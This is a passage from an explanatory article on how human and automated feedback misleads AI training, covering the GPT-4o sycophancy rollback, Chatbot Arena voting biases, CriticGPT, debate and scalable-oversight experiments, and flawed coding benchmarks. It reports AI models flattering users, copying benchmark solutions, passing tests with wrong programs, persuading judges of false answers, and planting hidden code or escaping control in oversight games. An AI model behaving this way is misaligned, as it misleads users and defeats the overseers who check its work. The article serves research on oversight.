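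A separate failure in the same project came from a programming mistake. The team had told raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, but the mistake reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model learned to write fluent text of that kind. The team was asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. The cause of bad behaviour needs checking, because someone who saw only the output might have blamed the raters, whose judgements were correct.

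### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), added that the update had introduced a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other changes in the update involved the model's memory of past conversations and more recent training data. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

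Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the effects of several changes can add up. Suppose, for illustration, that a flattering answer scores 0.5 points below a frank one, and that each of three changes raises the flattering answer's relative score by 0.2. The frank answer still leads by 0.3 after any one change, but the flattering answer leads by 0.1 after all three, so training favours it.

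OpenAI then checked the combined model in three ways before release. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

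The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used. The expert testers provided a more independent check, but OpenAI had no number from them to compare with the favourable statistics.

Over the weekend, users complained that the updated model's praise was excessive and inappropriate, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*. By Sunday OpenAI agreed, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours.

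The users who rewarded the behaviour may not have been the ones who complained about it. The same person could also have done both, because a thumbs-up applies to one answer at a time, and praise may be pleasant once but irritating when it appears in every reply. OpenAI similarly said in its first account that it had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said that behavioural problems could now block a release even if A/B tests looked good, and that some updates would go to volunteers first. These changes mostly concern how OpenAI detects sycophancy, and they leave users' ratings as a possible source of reward.

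The main cause seems to have been that some users preferred and rewarded sycophancy, which OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discourage. Users may also have missed errors, since people who welcome bad advice often do not know that it is bad. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports research in which people consistently preferred sycophantic models, even though a single conversation with one could make them less willing to repair a conflict.

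OpenAI wrote that the thumbs ratings "likely" amplified the shift, but it published no comparison of the model with and without the new reward, and outsiders cannot run one. The size of the ratings' effect is therefore uncertain. The explanation is still credible because OpenAI could inspect its own training and had little to gain from blaming a reward it had chosen to add.

### Users' ratings and paid raters' comparisons

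The GPT-4o case is weaker evidence about paid raters, because ChatGPT users give feedback under different conditions. Votes on the Chatbot Arena website share features with both paid ratings and ChatGPT user feedback.

| | Paid rater | ChatGPT thumbs rating | Chatbot Arena vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose prompt | Often someone else's | The user's own | The voter's own |
| What the person judges | Two or more answers | One answer | Two answers from unnamed models |
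| Who takes part | People the developer selects | Users who choose to respond | Anyone who visits the site |
| Instructions on what to reward | Usually | No | No |

Voluntary feedback can misrepresent the opinions of even the users who receive an answer. Suppose half of them are pleased by a flattering reply and half are uneasy about it. If 4% of the pleased users press thumbs-up and 1% of the uneasy ones press thumbs-down, 80% of the ratings will be positive. A developer can avoid this problem by paying a rater to judge every answer.

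Users also have some advantages over raters. Someone who runs the code ChatGPT wrote may discover a bug that no rater would have found in a few minutes, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the rating will rarely reflect an error that surfaces a week later. Shapira and colleagues also suspect that agreement appeals most to people judging answers to their own prompts, as users do.

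### Length, formatting and tone in public votes

Chatbot Arena converts votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry formula. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, an analysis that first appeared as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), added terms for style. With length alone, the formula becomes

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB + g × z)))

where sA and sB are the strengths of the two models, z is the difference between the answers' lengths divided by their combined length, and g measures how strongly length affects votes. If answer A has 600 tokens and answer B has 200, z is 0.5. With an invented g of 1, A would win 62% of votes even if the models were equally strong. Estimating g from all the votes allows the site to rank models as though their answers were the same length.

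Li and colleagues controlled for response length, headings, bold text and lists, and found that length had the largest effect. In the corrected ranking, two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose considerably.

A later analysis, Arena's *Sentiment Control*, used a language model to classify the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes, but very negative answers also beat neutral ones in 54%, perhaps because some users had asked the model to insult them.

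Neither analysis shows that voters missed errors. A longer answer may win because it explains its reasoning, and a statistical correction for length would then remove some real quality. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and propose randomised trials to separate the effects of length and quality.

Surge AI, which sells human feedback to AI developers and so has an interest in the question, checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, voters had preferred an answer that invented a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. They either missed the error or did not care about it. The 52% figure is hard to interpret, because a vote is not wrong just because Surge AI's staff disagreed with it, and two people choosing at random between two answers would disagree half the time.

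*From Lists to Emojis* reports that biased examples making up less than 1% of the data were enough to create a significant formatting bias in a model. It also reports that language models can exploit such biases to climb rankings, including Chatbot Arena's.

### Meta's Llama 4 entry

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. In *Llama 4*, the software developer Simon Willison quotes Meta's announcement that "an experimental chat version" of one model, Maverick, had scored 1417 on the site by then called LMArena. Meta offered a different version for download.

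LMArena published more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". When LMArena tested the unmodified Maverick, several older models outperformed it, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AI News reported. The experimental version also fell in the ranking when LMArena's analysis of tone corrected for style, sentiment and emojis.

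Meta described the experimental version as "optimized for conversationality". It is unclear from this description whether Meta trained it on votes, paid raters' comparisons or something else. The case does show that a developer could win many more votes with a variant tuned for conversation than with the model it released. Voters did like the style, so their votes were not necessarily mistaken, but it would be wrong to treat the score as a measure of how capable Llama 4 was.

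### Choosing a model by its votes

A developer can optimise for Chatbot Arena votes without training on them by entering several variants of a model and releasing the most popular. This is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on the site in the month before Llama 4's release, and ten that Google tested in the first three months of 2025. Developers did not have to publish every result. Many of these researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

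*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a test of how much chance affects Arena scores, in which the same Cohere model was entered twice under different names. It scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between the two. Arena replied in *Our response* that the difference is ordinary noise, since the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap. That is correct, but a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from the noise.

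The site's operators also argued that the benefit fades as new votes come in after release. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, equivalent to winning about 52% of votes instead of 50%. Singh and colleagues report much larger gains from a simulation, about 100 points for ten variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. The operators objected that those figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ.

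Both effects can occur together. Suppose 27 variants differ in their real appeal to voters with a standard deviation of 15 points, and chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 10 points to each measured score. The highest measured score will be about 36 points above the average, with 25 points from real appeal and 11 from luck. Collecting new votes will remove the 11 points but not the 25, which reflect a better model only if voters were right to prefer it.

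The site's operators are optimistic about that remainder. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, they wrote that if testing helps developers optimise for millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". This may be true for tone or readability, since voters know what they enjoy reading, but it is less convincing for factual answers that voters cannot check.

Singh and colleagues also found that training on the site's data could improve a model's performance on a related test, ArenaHard. As they raised the share of such data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on that test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefits on other tasks were limited. Arena pointed out that a language model judges the answers to ArenaHard's 500 questions, so the result does not measure human votes.

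The site said its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024 and were open to all developers. It promised to state explicitly that developers could test several variants. If a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, the site would also label the model's score provisional until it received 2,000 new votes after release. Willison criticised the site's first replies for not addressing selective publication. The new votes can correct a score that was high by chance, but a developer can still choose the variant whose style voters like best.

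### Goblins in ChatGPT

In 2026, OpenAI found that a reward had led its models to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in unrelated answers. Mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that OpenAI and some users noticed a larger increase after GPT-5.4, which led to the discovery.

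The source was training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. One reward signal gave higher scores to answers that mentioned these creatures than to otherwise similar answers that did not. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Its responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other ChatGPT responses.

The habit also spread to responses outside that personality. In Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*, OpenAI explains that later training can reinforce a rewarded habit, especially when developers reuse a model's answers in fine-tuning or preference data. If both answers in a comparison mention goblins, raters who dislike the habit cannot vote against it.

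The goblins are a clear example of a proxy reward favouring something the developer did not want. But the case is not evidence of rater error, because a reward for style can come from another model or a fixed rule as easily as from people. It was also easy to detect by searching for the word "goblin", whereas a habit of stating doubtful facts with confidence would have no such word to search for.

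OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward signal, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. It never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*.

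## Experiments that help or replace the human rater

If raters reward wrong answers because they miss the errors, helping them find errors should make their comparisons more reliable. Developers can also replace raters by rewarding a model when its answers pass tests or get high scores from another model. Researchers have tried both approaches, usually measuring the accuracy of the resulting judgements without training a policy on them.

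*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an encouraging early trial in which people chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering difficult questions. People with the assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it. But the assistant was a general chatbot with no special training in finding faults.

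### Training a critic on planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques of code. This training was subject to the problem they wanted to solve, because raters might not recognise a good critique of a difficult program.

To make critiques easier to judge, the researchers had contractors insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. Each contractor described the bug as if they had found it in a code review. They also tested it on an existing critic model, aiming for bugs that the model missed at least once in three attempts. The same contractor then compared several critiques of the altered program and could easily tell which ones had caught the bug, because they knew where it was.

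Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse in automated evaluations, probably because contractors agreed less often about which critique was better when they had no known bug to refer to. By a rough extrapolation, a larger model without the special training would have needed about 30 times the pretraining compute to match CriticGPT.

For comparison, contractors from the group that produced ChatGPT's training data also wrote critiques. They had a median of five years' Python experience, spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program and could run the code, but the models still caught far more of the planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries, and lastly to the difficulty of some bugs.

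Other contractors compared critiques without knowing who or what had written them:

| Bugs in the code | Critiques compared | First one preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | CriticGPT or a person | More than 80% |
| Caught earlier by a rater | CriticGPT or a person | 62.8% |
| Caught earlier by a rater | A person with CriticGPT or a person alone | 60.4% |
| Caught earlier by a rater | CriticGPT or ChatGPT | 62.7% |

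The last three figures have standard errors of two to three percentage points. They concern mistakes that ChatGPT made on its own, which makes them more realistic than the first. But raters had already caught all of these mistakes, because the team selected programs that a rater had marked down for a clear fault. The 62.8% therefore shows that CriticGPT describes visible errors well, but is weak evidence of how it handles errors that raters overlook.

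The planted bugs were harder to find, but people invented them, and they differ from the mistakes models make. CriticGPT learned to ignore many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

### Answers that a rater had called flawless

McAleese and colleagues also tested whether CriticGPT could find errors that raters had overlooked. They ran it on a large set of ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that one rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT pointed out a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these reviews, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check, second raters who saw no critique gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

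It would be wrong to conclude that 24% of the "flawless" answers were faulty. Nobody reviewed the answers in which CriticGPT found nothing, so the share of confirmed problems in the whole set depends on how often it raised one, and the team gives no figure for that:

| Answers in which the critic raises a problem | Confirmed problems in the whole set |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 25% | 6% |
| 50% | 12% |

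If CriticGPT flagged fewer than a quarter of the answers, a second rater reading every answer would have found more low ratings than a review of only the flagged ones. CriticGPT would still have saved a lot of work, because about one in four reviews of flagged answers found a problem, compared with one in 17 second readings without it.

The 6% figure is also not the error rate of the whole set, because a second rater can miss the same error as the first. Reviewers may also have confirmed some problems that weren't real, since they had just read an argument that the answer was faulty.

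The gap between 24% and 6% also has two possible causes. CriticGPT may have picked out the more doubtful answers, or its critiques may have shown reviewers what to look for. Asking people to review the flagged answers without the critiques would separate the two. The closer the share they marked down was to 24%, the more of the gap would come from selection rather than the critiques. Either way, the test turned up hundreds of errors in data OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT, which is good evidence that its raters were missing some.

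### Invented bugs

CriticGPT also reports bugs that don't exist. CriticGPT and ChatGPT both invented bugs much more often than people did and made more trivial complaints, although CriticGPT did both less often than ChatGPT. Even in the "/safedir" example, where it found the real flaw, it overstated how serious some other features of the code were. According to OpenAI, raters sometimes make mistakes after reading about an invented bug.

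A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to include a false one. The team controlled this balance by having the model write 28 candidate critiques and keeping the one with the highest value of

reward model score + λ × number of passages criticised

where λ is a number the developer sets. Suppose one critique scores 1.0 and criticises two passages, while another scores 0.4 and criticises five. With λ at 0.1 the shorter critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9, and with λ at 0.3 the longer one wins by 1.9 to 1.6.

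McAleese and colleagues do not know which balance would produce the best training data. Adding false alarms to the earlier model of a single comparison shows why it matters. Suppose the rater believes a complaint about only one of the two answers and therefore picks the other. A rater who believes complaints about both answers, or about neither, picks the flawed one 70% of the time because it is more polished. With invented rates, and assuming that the two kinds of complaint are independent, the results are:

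| Rater | Finds the real flaw | Believes in an invented flaw | Sound answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 40% | 5% | 56% |
| With an accurate critic | 70% | 5% | **76%** |
| With a critic that invents some flaws | 70% | 30% | 62% |
| With a critic that invents many flaws | 70% | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, raters find far more real flaws than they would alone, and their comparisons are worthless.

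People can reduce the damage by checking the critic's claims. When contractors edited CriticGPT's comments, they mostly kept or deleted them and seldom added their own. Together, the contractors and CriticGPT wrote critiques about as thorough as CriticGPT's alone, with fewer invented bugs. This filtering depends on the person being able to tell a true complaint from a false one, which is hard when a comment recommends a function the rater has never heard of, such as `commonpath()`.

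### Choosing between two programs

Most of these results concern the quality of critiques, whereas RLHF learns from choices between answers. In a smaller experiment, McAleese and colleagues tested whether critiques help people make such choices. Each pair of ChatGPT programs for a difficult competition problem included one that passed all the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct program and could not run the code. Their accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, and seeing a critique of each program made no significant difference.

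The team suspects that the critic was too weak. They sampled many programs to find a correct one for each problem, but only one critique per program, and the critiques did not identify the bugs. They also used an early version of the critic, without the search over candidates. A better critic might well have helped, but the result shows that raters can prefer a model's critiques to a person's on one set of programs and still gain nothing from the model's critiques when choosing between two other programs.

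To settle whether critics improve RLHF, a developer would train one policy on comparisons from raters with a critic and another on comparisons from raters without one, then measure which writes better code. McAleese and colleagues considered this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs leads to a better policy. They say it might not, because a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own. For example, if every rater used the same critic and it never mentioned a certain kind of flaw, raters might stop looking for that flaw, and training would not penalize the policy for producing it.

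### Debate about hidden evidence

Hearing the other side might help a rater who can't judge a critique. In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge chooses between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, hoping that a false claim would be harder to defend than to refute.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judges could not. For comparison, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question the model.

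| Help for the judge | Human judges correct | Model judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | **88%** | **76%** |

The team then made the arguments more persuasive, for instance by sampling several and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Model judges became less accurate with a single adviser but more accurate in debates, because in debates the extra persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more. The single-adviser result resembles Wen and colleagues' finding that a model trained for approval can mislead people. The debate result suggests that selecting for persuasiveness can make judges more accurate when the adviser has an opponent, at least when the right answer has better evidence.

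Judges in these debates relied on quotations that software had checked against the story. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without the software, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right.

RLHF raters can usually see the whole answer, so they often lack skill or knowledge rather than access to the text. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate in this situation as well. Weaker models acted as judges on nine sets of questions, including maths, code and logic. Debate always beat a single adviser. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

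In another version of the experiment, the single adviser chose which answer to defend. The judge accepted the adviser's answer equally often whether it was right or wrong, so training the adviser on those verdicts could reinforce its mistakes. In a debate, the judge rejected wrong choices much more often than with a single adviser, and right choices only slightly more often.

Debate depends on truth having an advantage, and that advantage may be small when people have little idea of the answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which language models tried to change people's minds. When people began unsure, the models were as persuasive arguing for false claims as for true ones. They were less successful with falsehoods when people were already confident of the truth. Truth also gave models less of an advantage than it gave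 human persuaders, possibly because models are more persuasive in general. However, these were conversations without an opponent who could object, as there would be in a debate.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a judge that can see everything. In their version, one model proposes an answer and defends it. A critic running on the same model says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is right. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

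The tasks were 976 competition programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark. Both have known answers, so the team could check every verdict. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages a score for right answers and a score for wrong ones. If 70 of 100 answers are right, a judge that accepts everything is correct 70% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.41.

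The team also reviewed a sample of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself or only summarised what it had been given.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked for itself, without → with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | **+14.0 points** | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | **+14.0 points** | 88% → 91% |
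| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | **+15.7 points** | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

The small changes in the last two rows are consistent with no effect, but the experiment could have missed gains of up to about three to five points.

In the three successful pairings, debate lowered the judge's false positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the judge rejected right answers about as often as before. For OpenAI's argument, reducing false positives is more useful than reducing false negatives, because a policy rewarded for a wrong answer learns to repeat it.

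Part of the fall arises because the team compared debate with a proposer's one-sided defence, which makes a judge more willing to accept the proposer's answer, right or wrong. The team also tested the effect of adding only the critic's first statement to the bare answer. Claude Opus 4.5 then accepted 33.3 percentage points more of the right answers but also 8.5 points more of the wrong ones. Without the critic, it had rejected too many answers it couldn't work out itself, and the critic mostly corrected that. The other two judges accepted far fewer wrong answers when they saw the critic's statement.

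Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between successes and failures to two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge that sees only the answer. The judge must also check the critic's statement rather than simply repeat it. When both conditions held, the judge's verdicts were about as accurate as the critic's. In the two pairings where the critic was no better than the judge, the judge also checked less once a critic was present. Because the two conditions failed together, the experiment cannot show whether one of them would have been enough. They call this pattern a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings.

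RLHF's original justification, that judging is easier than producing, did not predict which pairings would succeed. In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at finding them, but this did not help a judge who could already check answers as well as that model could.

Debate also helps less when the judge is better. When Qwen3.5-122B judged programs from its own model family, macro-F1 without a critic rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while macro-F1 with a critic stayed at about 0.84. Debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. The judge's instructions matter too. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to trace through an example before deciding. Removing these instructions improved Qwen3.5-35B's score without a critic and reduced debate's advantage to 7.3 points, which the team regards as the more reliable estimate. In some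 debates, the sceptical judge had invented counterexamples to correct programs, often through arithmetic errors.

Later rounds of argument added little. In the successful pairings, verdicts based on the critic's first statement matched those from the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. In the programming tests, having a second model defend its own answer did not help either. The judge needed only one independent critique, which is the kind of help CriticGPT gives.

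Elasky and colleagues used no human judges in these debates and did not train a policy on the verdicts. Still, their first condition fits the failed test with human contractors, in which the critic could not help because it could not find the bugs. People with a few minutes per answer may struggle to meet the second condition, since checking a critic's claim takes time.

Recchia and colleagues point out that most such experiments record whether the judge rejected a wrong answer, but not whether the judge found the flaw in it. A judge who rejects a wrong answer for the wrong reason may do worse on harder problems. On some of the tasks in their study, experts were better at finding flaws than the leading models of early 2025, so a model critic from that time might not have helped an expert rater much.

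### Wider gaps in ability

OpenAI is most concerned about models that know more than anyone who could judge them. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how well oversight would work as the gap between models and their overseers widens. They pitted a weaker language model, acting as guard, against a stronger one and rated each with the Elo system used in chess. The contests included debates, a search for harmful behaviour hidden in code, the party game Mafia and a simulated attempt by an AI system to escape control.

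They then calculated the chance that oversight succeeds when a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which in turn oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so although a guard with a lead of 200 Elo points wins 76% of the time, three such wins in a row happen only 44% of the time. For an overall gap of 400 points in general ability, Engels and colleagues put the chance of success at 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other three contests. All four chances fall as the gap grows.

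These are projections from curves fitted to games between models, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The differences between the games are more informative. In debates about commonly misunderstood facts, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In the coding game, more capable models produced working hidden behaviour more often, but the guard found working examples no harder to spot. This is slight evidence against the idea that errors become subtler as models improve, but the models had planted this behaviour on purpose, and much of it would have been obvious to a person.

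### Rewards from automatic tests

When automatic tests alone determine a program's reward, tidy comments and confident explanations have no effect on that reward. If such checks were available and reliable for most tasks, OpenAI's argument would be largely obsolete.

Reliable tests are hard to write, as two audits of coding benchmarks show. SWE-bench Verified, released in 2024, contains 500 human-checked problems from real software projects. OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had reviewed the problems that models often failed, about 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those flawed problems make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI also warned that models had increasingly seen the problems and their solutions in training.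 Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but also withdrew that recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some are too strict, some too vague and some misleading. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied the solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Those models could score well without solving the problems, and no human rater was involved.

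Both audits examined tests used to evaluate finished models, not to reward models during training. Training tasks taken from real projects in the same way would probably have similar faults. A test that is too strict withholds the reward for correct work. If it requires a function name that the task never mentions, it also rewards a model for guessing or remembering the name. A test that is too lenient rewards wrong programs, just as a rater who misses an error does.

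We can learn little about lenient tests from the figures for SWE-bench Verified, because OpenAI reviewed problems that models often failed, and lenient tests are more likely to turn up among problems that models pass. Finding a lenient test means checking passing solutions for errors, which is the task that raters find difficult.

Even a few lenient tests can do harm on difficult problems. Suppose a set of tests accepts every correct program and 2% of the wrong ones:

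| Correct programs in 100 attempts | Wrong programs accepted | Share of rewards for wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% |
| 10 | about 2 | 15% |
| 1 | about 2 | **66%** |

When a model rarely solves a problem, most of the programs that earn it a reward can be wrong, even though the tests reject 98% of wrong programs. Wen and colleagues' policy, which learned to pass two simple tests, is an extreme example of what this can lead to.

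Tests are still easier to repair than raters' habits, because a developer only has to add a missing case once. Critics can also help repair tests. Elasky and colleagues held debates about problems from BigCodeBench, another coding benchmark. The arguments exposed mismatches between the tests and the written instructions, which the team used to build a corrected version.

### Rubrics and AI judges

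When no program can check an answer, a developer can use a rubric, which lists things a good answer should contain or avoid. A language model scores the answer on each item, and the sum of the scores is the reward. Several small judgements can be easier to make than one large one. For example, it is simpler to decide whether a medical answer asks about other medicines than whether it is good advice overall.

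But the rubric covers only what its writers thought of. Suppose it has five items worth a point each, and none of them concerns the dose. An answer that recommends a dangerous dose can score five out of five, while a safe answer that leaves out one item scores four. People's blind spots still affect the reward, but through the rubric instead of each comparison. The advantage is that experts can spend hours on a rubric that a developer will apply thousands of times.

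Broad items also bring back the problem of people interpreting the same word differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. Each could apply their own meaning so consistently that repeating the questions would not reveal the problem. A model that applies such an item will also use a particular meaning, which may not be the one the developer intended.

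An AI judge can also work without a rubric, by reading two answers and choosing the better one. It is cheap, doesn't tire and can keep judging a policy's answers as they change during training. Elasky and colleagues note that such judges are known to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and answers like their own. Khan and colleagues found strong biases of this sort, so they limited the length of the arguments and had the model judge each debate twice, with the order reversed the second time.

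Those corrections work for biases people already know about, but they don't help a judge that cannot see an error. In the programming tests, Qwen3.5-35B had a macro-F1 of only 0.66 when it judged a stronger model's programs unaided. A larger judge reached 0.80, so judges improve with capability, but they were far from reliable on problems of this difficulty. The critics also made mistakes, mostly by approving wrong answers rather than inventing objections to right ones, and a judge that trusts the critic will make the same mistakes.

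A single AI judge used throughout training also tends to overlook the same flaws every time, and the policy needs to find only one of them to exploit the judge. Kirchner and colleagues' smallest verifiers remained exploitable in this way through several rounds of retraining, even though they had learned from correct labels.

### Tasks without a checkable answer

Automatic checks cover some parts of a task better than others:

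| Task | What software can check | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Competition programming | Results on the chosen tests | Cases that nobody tested |
| Maths with a numerical answer | The final number | Whether the reasoning is sound and readable |
| Questions about a long document | Whether quotations are genuine | Whether they support the answer |
| Research proposals | Very little in advance | Hidden assumptions and flaws in the design |
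| Emotional support or political advice | Very little | What a good answer would be |

When a task has a good set of tests or an answer key, using it removes most of the raters' influence on whether the model learns to be correct. But these checks don't make the model's work easy to follow, as Kirchner and colleagues found when they rewarded only the final answer to maths problems.

The last two rows lack a check for different reasons. A research proposal can be plainly wrong, for example because it confuses two possible causes, but nobody may find out until someone does the research. OpenAI's argument applies fully to such work, and Elasky and colleagues list research ideas, experimental design and long-term planning among the areas where correctness is hard to verify. They suggest a critic could point out a hidden assumption to the judge, but have not tested this.

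Questions of emotional support or political neutrality may have no agreed answer. A critic could still catch a factual mistake in a supportive reply, but it could not determine how supportive the reply should be.

Longer work is also harder to check. CriticGPT learned from short answers with errors that a comment could point to in one place. An agent that works for hours across many files can make a mistake that is visible only when someone compares several of them, and McAleese and colleagues did not test such errors. OpenAI expected that even an expert with a model's help may not be able to correctly judge the result of a sufficiently complex task.
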